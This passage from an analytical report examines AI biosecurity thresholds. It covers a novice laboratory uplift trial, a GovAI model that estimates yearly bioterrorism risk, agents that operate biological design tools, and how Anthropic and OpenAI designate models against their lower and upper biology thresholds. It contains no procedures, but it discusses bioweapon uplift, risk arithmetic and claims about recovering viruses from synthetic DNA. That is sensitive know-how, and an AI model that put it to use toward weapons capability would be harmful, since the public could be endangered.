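| Cell culture, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |
| A typical task, estimated from all five | – | – | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

Four participants with models and five participants without them succeeded on the main endpoint. The clearest benefit was in cell culture, where participants with models succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in cell culture success fell just short of statistical significance among all participants, but was significant among those who attended regularly.

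Few people finished the harder tasks, so Hong and colleagues afterwards pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimated that models make a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The interval around this estimate includes no benefit, but they put the probability of some benefit at about 85%. They also split the four main tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the group with models completed the step.

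The small gains at each step did not appear to multiply into a large one. Three 1.42-fold gains would multiply to almost threefold, but the same analysis estimated only a 1.32-fold gain over the whole core sequence, with an upper limit of 2.35. DNA assembly probably limited the overall gain, because it was the one task that the group with models finished less often.

How strongly this result supports the 2025 designations depends on how one reads OpenAI's High threshold, which is ambiguous. If a model must "enable" novices to finish something they could not finish before, the trial provides no evidence that mid-2025 models did so. If meaningful assistance along the way is enough, helping novices get further in almost every step might count.

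### Why high test scores did not carry over

The same generation of models scored about twice the expert average on the Virology Capabilities Test, so it would have been reasonable to expect them to help novices a lot in the lab. Experts and experienced forecasters in a companion survey expected 27% of novices with models to complete the core sequence, compared with 12% of those without.

The trial's results only partly support the usual explanation, which is that people cannot learn hands-on skill from text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which fits that explanation. The results of the individual tasks fit it less well. Cell culture depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, yet more than half of the novices managed it without a model, and models helped more clearly there than in any other task. DNA assembly depends more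 on analysing sequences and choosing the right fragments and reagents. Models often got these wrong, so participants who used them submitted their first requests for materials sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones.

At least part of the shortfall was therefore intellectual, and general progress can remove that part. Liu and colleagues have since found that AI agents beat the median human expert at designing DNA fragments for assembly. A novice using such an agent might get past the step that held people back in 2025, although nobody appears to have tested this with novices.

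Novices may also fail to get a model to do all it can, a problem researchers call elicitation. Experts who know the technical terms write the test questions, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice a wrong answer. In the computer-based trial, models alone often did better than the novices using them, which supports this explanation. In the laboratory, 40% of participants with models never uploaded an image, an obvious way to get help with a sick-looking culture. However, participants who used models more were not significantly more successful at cell culture, so greater use is probably not enough by itself.

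The trial's small size explains why it found no significant difference, but does not fully explain the gap between its estimate and the one for computer-based tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. With the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A small sample makes an estimate less certain, but does not bias it downwards. The interval for a typical laboratory task ends at 2.62, and the interval for computer-based tasks starts at 2.63. The trials measured different things, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against comparing such estimates directly, but it would be surprising if the whole difference were due to chance.

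The age of the evidence is a bigger problem. The trial ended in August 2025. One of the models it used, o3, scored 43.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test when SecureBio introduced the test. Since the trial, Claude Mythos Preview has scored 57%. No comparable laboratory trial with newer models seems to have appeared. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (September 2026) calls the laboratory evidence mixed and concludes that AI helps mainly with digital tasks. It also cites a later analysis, which argues that tacit knowledge is less of a barrier than others claim and that current models can accurately guide someone through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. Real help requires accurate guidance, but the Boston trial shows that novices with good guidance can still fail.

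### From ten percentage points to a yearly risk

Even a well-measured gain in a laboratory does not show how much danger it adds. Righetti (2025) tries to estimate the danger from such a gain in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI. He considers a "lone wolf", meaning one to five people acting without direction from a state or a terrorist organisation, who make a known virus to start an epidemic. In his main scenario, AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a virus of moderate complexity from 1% to 11%. It also helps them write a satisfactory plan of attack.

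Righetti multiplies six quantities:

expected deaths per year = people × laboratory success × operational success × intent × chance of an epidemic × deaths per epidemic

Operational success is the chance that someone who can make the virus also overcomes the obstacles outside the laboratory. (His tables label this row as the share who are caught or stopped, but his totals only work if it is the share who succeed.) Intent is the share of capable people who would try in a given year. For graduates in the main scenario, the central values give:

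20 million × 11% × 26% = 572,000 capable people

572,000 × 0.06 per million × 20% = 0.7% chance of an epidemic per year

He does the same for about 150,000 biologists with laboratory PhDs and 200 million other people, and adds the three groups together. The scenario changes several inputs at once, so the table shows the effect of changing each one separately, using his central values.

| Change, added to those above it | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
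|---|---|
| None | 0.16% |
| Graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
| PhD biologists' success doubles, and other people's rises tenfold | 0.69% |
| Graduates and other people become twice as likely to try | 1.14% |

Righetti's own simulations give 0.15% for the first row and 1.05% for the last. He estimates that expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Multiplying his central values gives about twice as many deaths in both cases, presumably because his estimates come from simulations over wide ranges.

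The ten-point gain, which a trial with graduates could measure, triples the risk. The remaining increase, by a factor of about 2.4, comes from judgements about what else would change. The largest is that more people would try if they expected to succeed. Better attack plans add nothing to the result, because he assumes that AI's help with operations roughly offsets the lower operational success rate that newcomers would otherwise have. People who needed no AI to make a virus are probably more able than average.

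Intent matters as much as skill in this model, but there is much less evidence about intent. If graduates' laboratory success alone rose to 10%, expected deaths would stay below 10,000 a year. If one capable graduate in a million tried each year but skill did not change, the figure would stay below 33,000. With both changes, it would exceed 100,000. In the main scenario, the 90% range for the yearly risk runs from 0.15%, the central estimate without AI, to almost 13%.

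Six subject-matter experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the model. By their median estimates, the scenario would raise the yearly risk from 0.1% to 0.6% and expected deaths from 2,000 to 8,000. The six experts' median for expected deaths rose less, from 5,000 to 7,000. The reviewers had read a draft of the reasoning behind the model before they answered, so their agreement is weaker support for it than independent estimates would be.

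The laboratory trial, of which Righetti was a senior author, gives a rough idea of how far mid-2025 models were from this scenario. The two groups had four successes in 77 and five in 76, so a standard 95% interval for the difference extends to a gain of about seven percentage points. The trial was too small to rule out a doubling of a low success rate, but it is evidence against a gain of ten points. The comparison with the scenario is loose because the trial's tasks were separate and simplified, staff supplied all the materials, and the work lasted eight weeks instead of three months.

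The trial also paid people to keep going, whereas a real attacker might give up. Righetti estimates that only about a third of people who put in one month of effort would continue for three months, and about 8% for a year. Forecasters expect most successes without AI to come from graduates who persist for at least a year. A model that mainly saves time could therefore matter a great deal, because it would make success possible for the many who stop early. Participants with models progressed faster in cell culture, but not on the core sequence as a whole.

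### Agents that operate biological tools

In these trials, people asked a model questions and did the laboratory work themselves. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) describes a different route, in which a general-purpose agent operates specialised biological software for someone who could not use it alone. The software includes AI models trained on biological data, which can predict a protein's shape or propose new genetic sequences.

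Using such a tool takes expertise in choosing the right one, preparing the inputs, writing scripts and interpreting the output. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, a journalist with a PhD in neuroscience describes looking up a protein in the database of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's structure-prediction tool, and being unable to do much with what she found. Getting access is often easier. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites an analysis in which 61.5% of the tools classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source.

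A general agent could supply the missing expertise, and the Frontier Model Forum points out that it would only have to be good at planning, coding and running software, without advancing biology. According to the Forum, a RAND assessment from June 2026 found that agents can already carry out initial tasks in selecting and operating several biological tools. If this continues, a model could become more dangerous in biology by becoming a better programmer, and it would be appropriate for a threshold to respond to general progress. The argument also complicates the call to focus on specialised biological models, since a general model may be what enables a novice to use them.

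This argument is good for the upper threshold but weaker for the lower one. Design tools matter most to somebody who wants a novel organism, whereas the lower threshold concerns known weapons, whose designs already exist. The tools also produce only a digital design, which someone still has to turn into a working organism. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, no published study has yet taken an AI-designed novel human pathogen from design to experimental confirmation. The Forum calls its concerns preliminary and cites no trial comparing novices with and without such agents.

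Automated laboratories could change this by doing the physical work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a system of AI agents and a two-armed robot that grew cells about as well as people do by hand. In early 2026, Transformer judged that many bioengineering tasks still had too many steps to automate fully.

Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer worried more about sophisticated actors than about novices. They considered a disgruntled virologist with an AI model more dangerous than an untrained person with the same model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also expects people with basic university training to gain more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. The lower threshold still covers people with basic university training, but none of the developers' definitions of a novice includes a trained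 virologist.

The GovAI model's central values fit the experts' view of the present. Without help from AI, biologists with PhDs account for about three-quarters of the yearly risk, although graduates outnumber them by more than a hundred to one. In the main scenario, graduates account for about 60%. On these figures, help to novices becomes the larger danger only if laboratory success rises by much more than any public trial has yet measured.

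## Will the lower threshold capture every capable science model?

In trials so far, models have helped novices much less with laboratory work than with written tasks. Anthropic has nevertheless treated every model it has released since November 2025 as above its lower threshold, including its smallest. In July 2026, OpenAI did the same with all three sizes of GPT-5.6. This is mostly because the companies measure a model's help against a fixed baseline, even as models improve, and apply the safeguards unless they can show that the model falls short of the threshold.

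### How a fixed baseline adds up small gains

To illustrate how the baseline works, suppose 2% of novices can finish a laboratory task with the tools of the baseline year. The threshold is a threefold gain, and four successive models raise the share to 3%, 5%, 8% and 12%.

| | Novices who succeed | Gain over the fixed baseline | Gain over the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline tools | 2% | – | – |
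| Model 1 | 3% | 1.5× | 1.5× |
| Model 2 | 5% | 2.5× | 1.7× |
| Model 3 | 8% | 4× | 1.6× |
| Model 4 | 12% | 6× | 1.5× |

Model 3 crosses the threshold when models are compared with the fixed baseline, and so does every later model that is at least as good. If each model is instead compared with the previous one, none of them crosses, even though novices end up six times as likely to succeed.

The models in the example would reach the trigger even if they had improved only at explaining papers and diagnosing failed experiments. A higher trigger would delay the crossing but not prevent it. At this pace of about 1.6-fold per model, a threefold trigger lasts for two models and a tenfold trigger for five.

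Progress could stall before then. If one step kept novice success below 6% no matter how good the advice was, no model would reach a threefold gain. The Boston laboratory trial gives some reason to take this seriously, because DNA assembly held back participants with models at least as much as those without. A fixed baseline therefore captures every capable science model only if models' improvements in general science keep raising novices' success rate.

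Cheaper models reach the same capabilities a little later. A small model released alongside model 4 might bring novices only to 5%, below the threshold, and its successor might bring them to 8%.

OpenAI defines its High threshold against a fixed baseline, the tools of 2021. Anthropic's CB-1 sentence has no such baseline, but the company still seems to use one when it tests models. Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Opus 4.8 that it measures uplift against what a well-resourced team could achieve without frontier models. As an example of what such a team would have, it gave the best models of 2023.

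### What the burden of proof adds

The example uses true success rates, but a developer has only estimates. Suppose a trial of one model estimates a twofold gain, with a 95% interval from 0.9 to 4.5 (also invented). The interval includes 1, so the model may not help at all, but it also includes 3, so the model may be over the threshold. A developer would designate this model if it had to rule out that the model crosses the threshold, but not if it needed proof that it does.

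The interval reaches a factor of about 2.25 above and below the estimate. For a trial with that precision, the cut-offs are:

estimate needed to rule out a threefold gain: below 3 ÷ 2.25 = 1.33

estimate needed to show a threefold gain: above 3 × 2.25 = 6.75

Even if trials estimated the four models' gains exactly, at 1.5, 2.5, 4 and 6, all four estimates would fall between these cut-offs. The developer could not rule out that model 1 had crossed the threefold threshold, or prove that model 4 had, although their true gains are half and twice the threshold. Under a rule-out standard, all four would receive the safeguards. In effect, the developer would apply safeguards to any model with an estimated gain above 1.33, even though the policy sets the threshold at threefold.

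A bigger trial would help, but the number of participants needed rises steeply as a model's estimated gain approaches the threshold. The margin of error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of participants. For a model with an estimated gain of 2, bringing the upper limit down to 3 takes about four times as many people, or about 600 if the first trial had 150. For an estimated gain of 2.5, it takes about twenty times as many, or about 3,000.

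It may be possible to rule out a large gain. The Boston researchers' pooled estimate of the gain on a typical laboratory task had an interval with an upper limit of 2.62. That would have narrowly excluded a threefold gain, if a developer had set its trigger there and accepted harmless tasks as a fair substitute for dangerous ones. But that result was for models from mid-2025.

### Anthropic's zone of ambiguity

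Anthropic described much the same situation when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. It admitted that its preset capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly approached a threshold, but the company remained very uncertain whether they had passed it. It used biology as its example of this "zone of ambiguity".

Anthropic's models had learned enough biology to pass most of the company's quick, easy tests. Anthropic could no longer make a strong case that the risk from a given model was low, or that it was high, because passing those tests does not show that a novice could make anything. It had supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but it called the results ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the trial finished. Anthropic released five more models between September 2025,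 just after the Boston trial ended, and the end of February 2026.

Anthropic has since given another reason why a modest test score would not clear a model. In the system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), it warned that its automated tests, which have time limits and a narrow scope, might not capture the risk from "improvements in general capabilities supporting biological research productivity". If so, a developer can't use those tests alone to rule out the risk, even when a model does badly on some of them.

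Anthropic's account deserves some caution because the company cited the ambiguity as one reason for changing its policy to make more modest unilateral commitments. Its other reasons were slow government action and the difficulty of meeting its own higher standards alone. But its description of the tests agrees with 2025 findings by Ho and Berg and by Shanghai AI Lab.

The ambiguity also weakened one of the threshold's original purposes. Anthropic had hoped that crossing an important threshold would give it evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. It now concedes that its uncertainty makes for "a weak external case". A company can put filters on its own model because it is unsure, but it is much harder to ask a competitor or a legislature to take on burdens for the same reason.

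### The record since late 2025

If the mechanism works as described, new models should continue to cross the lower threshold, and smaller models should cross it after a delay. Anthropic's record is easy to check because its Transparency Hub summarizes each model (Anthropic, 2026). The table combines that record with relevant decisions by OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

| Released | Models | Position on the lower threshold |
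|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Treated as above, because Anthropic could not clearly rule it out |
| October 2025 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Below, ruled out |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Treated as above |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Not reached |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | Treated as above |
| April and May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 | Treated as above |
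| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5, Sonnet 5 | Treated as above |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Treated as above |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna | Treated as High |
| August 2026 | Updated GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna | Treated as High |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 | Treated as above |
| October 2026 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Treated as above |

Since Haiku 4.5, Anthropic has listed fifteen models, and it gave all of them the protections for its lower threshold. (Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same model with different safeguards, as are Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1.)

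In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic wrote that it applies CB-1 protections "by default to new models at the public frontier". It also wrote that once the safeguards for a threshold are in place, it may analyse in less detail whether a model has crossed that threshold, because the question is "less load-bearing" for its assessment of risk.

This is a sensible way to spend a testing budget, but it means a CB-1 designation now provides little information about the model that receives it. With Haiku 5.5, Anthropic went further than its stated default. Anthropic describes the model as not at the frontier, so it ran only automated tests, with no human experts or participants. Haiku 5.5 scored about the same as or higher than Sonnet 5 on four tests related to CB-1, and below Opus 5, and Anthropic treated it as meeting CB-1.

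Most later designations are based on earlier ones. Anthropic explains its treatment of Opus 5 by saying the model is broadly more capable than previous models it had "conservatively treated" as able to help novices. It treated Sonnet 5 the same way as Sonnet 4.6. It had released Sonnet 4.6 under ASL-3 after automated tests put that model at or below the level of Opus 4.6, which had the same safeguards. This chain of designations began with Opus 4 in May 2025, and Anthropic never determined whether that model had crossed the threshold.

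The inference is sound when the new model is stronger. If Anthropic could not rule out that an older model had crossed the threshold, it can hardly rule it out for a better one. A result at or below the older model's level is less informative, because the new model could be on either side of the threshold. Yet Sonnet 4.6 received the same standard as Opus 4.6. A new model compared with one that already has the safeguards can therefore receive the same designation whether it does better or worse, unless it is weak enough to resemble a model that Anthropic has cleared.

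Anthropic also words its judgment more firmly in some places than in others. In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it writes "we judge that the model has CB-1 capabilities", and someone who reads only the card could easily conclude that Anthropic had settled the question. Anthropic is much more tentative in its Transparency Hub summary of the same model, where it says that it is difficult to be fully confident "whether any model passes" the threshold, and that it treats this one as passing.

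Nearly all of Anthropic's models now carry the CB-1 label, so the company has begun to distinguish them by their filters. Opus 5.5, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 have broader filters, which also restrict biology research that could be used for good or harm. Opus 5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 have only the narrower filters. Anthropic says Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 have narrower filters because they are weaker at developing new weapons, although none of the six models has crossed the upper threshold.

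OpenAI has extended its High designation from its strongest models to its cheapest. In August 2025, OpenAI treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High. Eleven months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) applied High for biological and chemical risk to the flagship, Sol; the lower-cost Terra; and Luna, the fastest and most cost-efficient of the three. In August 2026, OpenAI also treated updated versions of Sol and Luna as High, in a release that gave free users a new default model. The designation, first applied to a research agent for subscribers, now seems to cover a chatbot that anyone can use for free.

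OpenAI still tends to say that it is "treating" a model as High in biology, but its language about cybersecurity is firmer. OpenAI (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September, as its first model "to reach" the Critical level there. The difference may reflect better evidence about cybersecurity, since testers can ask a model to break into a computer but not to make a biological weapon.

OpenAI's framework reduces the pressure to find out whether a model really reaches the threshold. It applies to a new deployment that might plausibly reach a threshold whose risks "are not addressed by an existing Safeguards Report". Once the company has such a report for High, a new model with similar abilities and a similar release raises few new questions. For this reason, OpenAI expects most deployments to need few new safeguards. Designating another model as High then takes little extra work, whereas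 a study that might clear it would be expensive.

Models can remain below a threshold that has a fixed baseline. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement if, compared with 2024, it helps the company's researchers as much as giving each of them a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant would. OpenAI judged that none of the GPT-5.6 models reached it. That amount of help is fairly concrete, and OpenAI can observe its own staff at work, whereas the biology threshold describes the help only as "meaningful" and OpenAI cannot observe the people it is worried about.

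### Models that stayed below the line

In late 2025, a developer could still rule out that a model had crossed the threshold if the model was weak enough, as Anthropic did with Haiku 4.5. Anthropic reports that Haiku 4.5 scored below Sonnet 4, which had no ASL-3 safeguards, in most test categories. On one evaluation it scored slightly above Sonnet 4, but clearly below the models that had ASL-3 safeguards.

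But Haiku 4.5 was hardly a capable science model. When Anthropic later tested it for comparison on the gene-therapy task about viral shells, it did worse than a specialised protein model in every version of the test, while every Claude model from Opus 4.6 onwards beat the specialised model by reasoning alone. Haiku 4.5's successor, Haiku 5.5, crossed the lower threshold a year later. The exception therefore fits the prediction, because the small model crossed after the large ones.

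OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 after judging that it fell below its High threshold. The model scored between 42% and 44% on the Virology Capabilities Test in two sets of results from that year. Sonnet 5, which Anthropic treats as CB-1, scored 45%, according to the Anthropic card for Opus 5. The companies use different definitions, and their test conditions may differ too. Still, they placed two models with nearly the same virology scores on opposite sides of very similar thresholds, little more than a year apart. The simplest explanation is that expectations about what a developer can rule out had changed in the meantime.

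A model with published weights needs a harder test because anyone can retrain it. OpenAI counts releasing weights as a change that can require a new assessment, and it suggests retraining the model as part of the test. For gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025, OpenAI studied worst-case risks by training the larger model to be as good as possible at threat-related biological tasks, with access to a web browser. The retrained model still did worse overall than o3. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High and that it advanced the biological abilities of open models only marginally, if at all.

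The test was a serious attempt to find the model's limits, which makes gpt-oss a better exception than Haiku 4.5. But the margin was less comfortable than it looks, because OpenAI was comparing gpt-oss with o3, which it had described as close to the High threshold. Two days after releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI designated GPT-5 as High, though its biology scores were about the same as o3's. OpenAI would have had no obvious reason to rate an open-weight model as good as GPT-5 below High, and it could not have relied on filters to protect the model once people had copied the weights.

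Models derived from others can also be exempt. If OpenAI has determined that a model does not cross High, a distilled version (a smaller model trained to imitate it) ordinarily needs no additional safety measures. This made it easy to release cheap versions of older models, but it is of little use for versions of GPT-5.6, because OpenAI treats the whole family as High.

A developer could try to keep a generally capable model from gaining hazardous abilities by removing dangerous material from its training data. OpenAI did some of this for gpt-oss. *Deep Ignorance* tested the idea more thoroughly on models with about seven billion parameters. Filtering removed much of the hazardous knowledge without noticeable harm to unrelated abilities, and the models resisted extensive retraining on the missing material.

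However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for instance through a search tool. Novices may need help applying public papers more than they need the facts in them, and filtering is unlikely to remove a model's general skill in troubleshooting. No developer appears to have ruled out the lower threshold for a leading model because its training data was filtered. Filtering remains the most promising way for a very good science model to actually stay below the threshold, but public tests have covered only small models.

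Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro remains the clearest counterexample, because it was a leading general model. The company defines its threshold by outcomes, so it can accept that a model helps novices and still judge the expected harm too small to meet the threshold. OpenAI cannot do this under its High threshold. But one verdict is not enough to tell whether the wording made the difference, or whether later Gemini models would be judged the same way.

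xAI and Meta are harder to place because their 2025 frameworks asked different questions. xAI's main criterion for releasing a model was how often it answered restricted queries, with a limit of fewer than one in twenty. A very capable model could satisfy that by refusing. Meta's top level applied to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, which is a much higher bar than meaningful help to a novice. Neither company's rules would have put a model above the line merely because it was good at biology, so their records say little about whether thresholds such as High and CB-1 capture everything.

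### Whether a designation can be reversed

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have withdrawn a lower-threshold designation from any model. Anthropic reserved the right to remove the safeguards from Opus 4 if it later concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. It has since retired Opus 4, and its summary still lists the model under ASL-3. Anthropic's designation of Sonnet 4.5 was also a "precautionary, provisional action", and many later models have had at least the same protections.

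A study that could justify a reversal would probably finish too late to matter. In the invented example, a large enough study might clear model 1 just as the developer was releasing model 4.

One clause in OpenAI's framework could make a designation matter less as competitors catch up. If another company releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires of itself. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and remain more protective than the other company, with information to support this.

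The clause changes only the safeguards. Suppose a competitor gives away a model that brings novices to 8%. OpenAI's model 3 would then add nothing to what a novice could do without it, but it would stay above the threshold because its gain over 2021 tools is still fourfold. OpenAI could require weaker protections for it, though never as weak as the competitor's.

OpenAI therefore uses one baseline to decide what a model can do and another to help decide how strongly to protect it. In the framework, OpenAI also tells its Safety Advisory Group, the committee of company leaders that reviews these decisions, to consider the risk from competitors' models when judging whether safeguards are sufficient. The condition about overall risk is probably easiest to meet once an equally capable, unprotected model is widely used, because attackers could already turn to it. There is little sign so far that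 OpenAI has used the clause in biology, and when it released GPT-5.6, it described the safeguards as its most robust yet.

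## Can a threshold be worded so that general progress does not cross it?

Anthropic tried to write such a threshold in May 2026, when it replaced the definition of CB-2, its upper threshold. A month earlier, in its documentation for Claude Opus 4.7, it had conceded that many models met the old definition on a literal reading. Anterola and colleagues quote the company saying it "will likely revise" the text.

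Anthropic nevertheless placed Opus 4.7 below CB-2. According to thezvi's blog post *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, its reasoning on biology was that it had been comfortable with Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 was weaker. Anthropic was therefore already basing its decisions on something other than the threshold's literal wording, so outsiders could not use that wording to predict them.

### The old and new wording

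The new definition took effect on May 26, 2026, with version 3.3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Two days later, Anthropic printed the old and new definitions in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8. The table compares them and includes the new definition's footnotes.

| Clause | Old wording | New wording | What the change excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of help | "significantly help" | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier | Saving experts time on work they can do themselves |
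| Who gets it | "threat actors", such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | "a well-resourced team", such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes | Help with anything such a team can already do |
| Share of the work | "create/obtain and deploy" | "end-to-end agent design and deployment", including testing, formulation and dissemination | Help that leaves the team stuck at some stage |
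| Comparison | none | work that would otherwise require one of perhaps hundreds of world-leading specialists, with only the AI models of 2023 | Skills that thousands of scientists have |
| Severity | potential damage "far beyond" COVID-19 | consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Nothing, since this clause is now broader |

The clause about the kind of help makes the most difference. Under the old wording, the model that is better than its predecessor at working out why a cell culture has died could count as significant help if it saved an expert team several weeks. It doesn't count under the new wording, because many people can diagnose a failed culture and a team with recent PhDs already includes some of them. The same goes for summarising papers, writing analysis code and planning routine experiments.

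The comparison clause also changes how small gains add up. Its baseline is fixed at the AI of 2023, which at the lower threshold lets modest improvements accumulate until a model crosses. Gains in speed alone can't add up to crossing the new CB-2, because a model that makes a team two or even four times as fast still does not supply what a missing specialist would have supplied.

The clause about resources can make the threshold harder or easier to cross. A team with millions of dollars and well-trained biologists gains little from help with ordinary science. But such a team is also closer to its goal, so a model may have to contribute less to get it the rest of the way.

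None of these clauses excludes general progress at the highest level. World-leading specialists are scarce partly because they know things few others know, and partly because they have unusually good scientific judgment. A model could acquire that judgment through general training. In the gene-therapy test about viral shells, the Claude models did worse when Anthropic gave them an extra data set they were free to ignore. Anthropic took this as a sign that the models still struggle with strategic reasoning when a scientific problem is loosely defined. Researchers in every field would like that weakness fixed, and fixing it would bring a model closer to CB-2.

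### A clarification or a higher bar?

Anthropic calls the change "a clarification of the intent" of the old threshold. It believes its earlier arguments that a model fell short would work equally well under the new definition. Critics say the new threshold is higher. If so, a model below it could still be above the old one.

Anthropic's point about its earlier arguments does not rebut the critics' objection. If the new threshold is higher, any argument that a model falls below the old threshold also works for the new one. Anthropic would also have to show that any model below the new threshold was below the old one. On a literal reading this is false, because the company had said that many models met the old definition, and it has placed none of its own models above the new threshold.

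Anthropic's claim is about intent, so it is fairer to compare it with how the company applied the old threshold. In its February *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet "provide uplift to already well-resourced actors" in producing novel weapons. Two months later, the company conceded that many models gave significant help if the threshold was read literally. Unless it had changed its mind in between, it meant something stronger by "uplift" in February than saving experts some time. This suggests that Anthropic never intended to count routine assistance, which supports its claim.

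But if a model made an expert team much more likely to succeed, that would be uplift on any natural reading, even if the team still needed a specialist. The new definition excludes this case, and nothing in the February judgment suggests that Anthropic meant to exclude it then. In its policy changelog, Anthropic also writes that version 3.3 "revises" the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". It had described two April edits as clarifications that did not significantly change the policy's substance, but it did not describe this revision that way.

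The rewrite therefore seems to clarify how the threshold treats routine help and to raise the threshold for models that greatly strengthen a team of experts. It lowers the threshold for severity, because a weapon as harmful as COVID-19 now counts. The difference mattered little for Opus 4.8, which Anthropic considered weaker than Mythos Preview, but it mattered a great deal for the next model.

### How Claude Mythos 5 stayed below the threshold

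In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 could probably accelerate well-resourced expert teams working on novel biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success". It still concluded that the model did not cross CB-2, because it found the model too weak at open-ended ideation and at recovering from critical errors to substitute for most forms of world-class expertise. Anthropic called this conclusion "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models.

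It is hard to see how this model could have stayed below the threshold under the old wording, unless the weapons in question could do no more damage than COVID-19. It would probably have crossed the February threshold too, because materially increasing a well-resourced team's chances is uplift. This is the best evidence that the rewrite made the threshold harder to cross in practice.

Anthropic's reasoning also departs slightly from its own definition. The definition concerns the scarce expertise that is the *primary* barrier to novel weapons, but Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could not replace *most forms* of expertise. It added that replacing world-class experts "may now be possible in a few areas". Whether the model meets the definition depends on whether the primary barrier lies in one of those areas, not on how many there are.

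The company tested Mythos 5 with people as well as automated tasks:

- Five teams of three, each with a PhD biologist, an expert in operations and a skilled user of language models, worked on a catastrophic biological scenario.
- Ten PhD chemists worked separately on a novel chemical agent, seven with the model and three with only the internet.
- Six PhD biologists, each paired with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to solve a beneficial problem in biology under rules that required novel approaches.

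The exercise with the beneficial problem comes closest to the new wording, because it was meant to test whether generalists with a model could match world-leading specialists. According to jc-aiwiki, an unofficial summary of the system card, the generalists outperformed teams of specialists. If that is correct, Mythos 5 substituted for scarce expertise on at least one harmless problem, though six biologists are too few to establish much.

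Mythos 5 also did well in other science. Anthropic announced that Mythos 5, with only high-level human input, had trained a model that outperformed one recently published in the journal *Science* and was 100 times smaller. Yet Anthropic did not conclude from this that Mythos 5 had crossed CB-2. A very strong science model can therefore stay below the threshold under the new wording, which would not have been possible under a literal reading of the old wording.

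It may not do so for long, because the model's recorded weaknesses are mostly general ones. The experts who tested it on chemical weapons rated its help at or near specialist level in a few areas, but found that it made arithmetic errors, gave inconsistent estimates when asked again, started with over-optimistic plans, lost track of constraints in long sessions and struggled to go beyond published approaches. Engineers and accountants who use the model would also want most of these problems fixed.

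Mythos 5 stayed below CB-2, but Anthropic still added extra safeguards. It released the model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with the broader filters on biology research. When a request sets off one of these filters in the company's own apps, an older Opus model answers instead. Vetted users with beneficial projects can apply for fuller access. The wording of the threshold therefore made little practical difference to an ordinary biologist.

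Filters do not prevent theft, however. Anthropic thought that a highly sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have "a significant chance" of getting at the model's unprotected biological capabilities, for example by stealing the weights. The company kept its existing ASL-3 security while developing further protections. It rated the overall risk from novel weapons as low, but higher than for any previous model.

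### Other decisions about the upper threshold in 2026

The table gives Anthropic's main reason for placing each of these models below CB-2.

| Month | Model | Definition | Main reason for the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 | Old | Not yet able to give uplift to well-resourced actors |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Old | Limited scientific reasoning and strategic judgment |
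| April | Claude Opus 4.7 | Old | Weaker than Mythos Preview |
| May | Claude Opus 4.8 | New | Weaker than Mythos Preview |
| June | Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | New | Weak at ideation and recovery from errors |
| June | Claude Sonnet 5 | New | Less capable than the Opus and Mythos models |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | New | No more capable overall than Fable 5 |
| September | Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | New | Falls short of replacing rare experts |

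Anthropic holds its judgment of Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty" and gave Fable 5.1 the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

Half of the verdicts in the table rely on comparison with a stronger model. Such comparisons have tended to place new models above the lower threshold, while here they are used to conclude that new models are below the higher one. That conclusion is sound as long as the stronger model really is below the threshold. But Anthropic had only limited confidence about Mythos 5, the model behind Fable 5, so it cannot be more confident than that about Opus 5.

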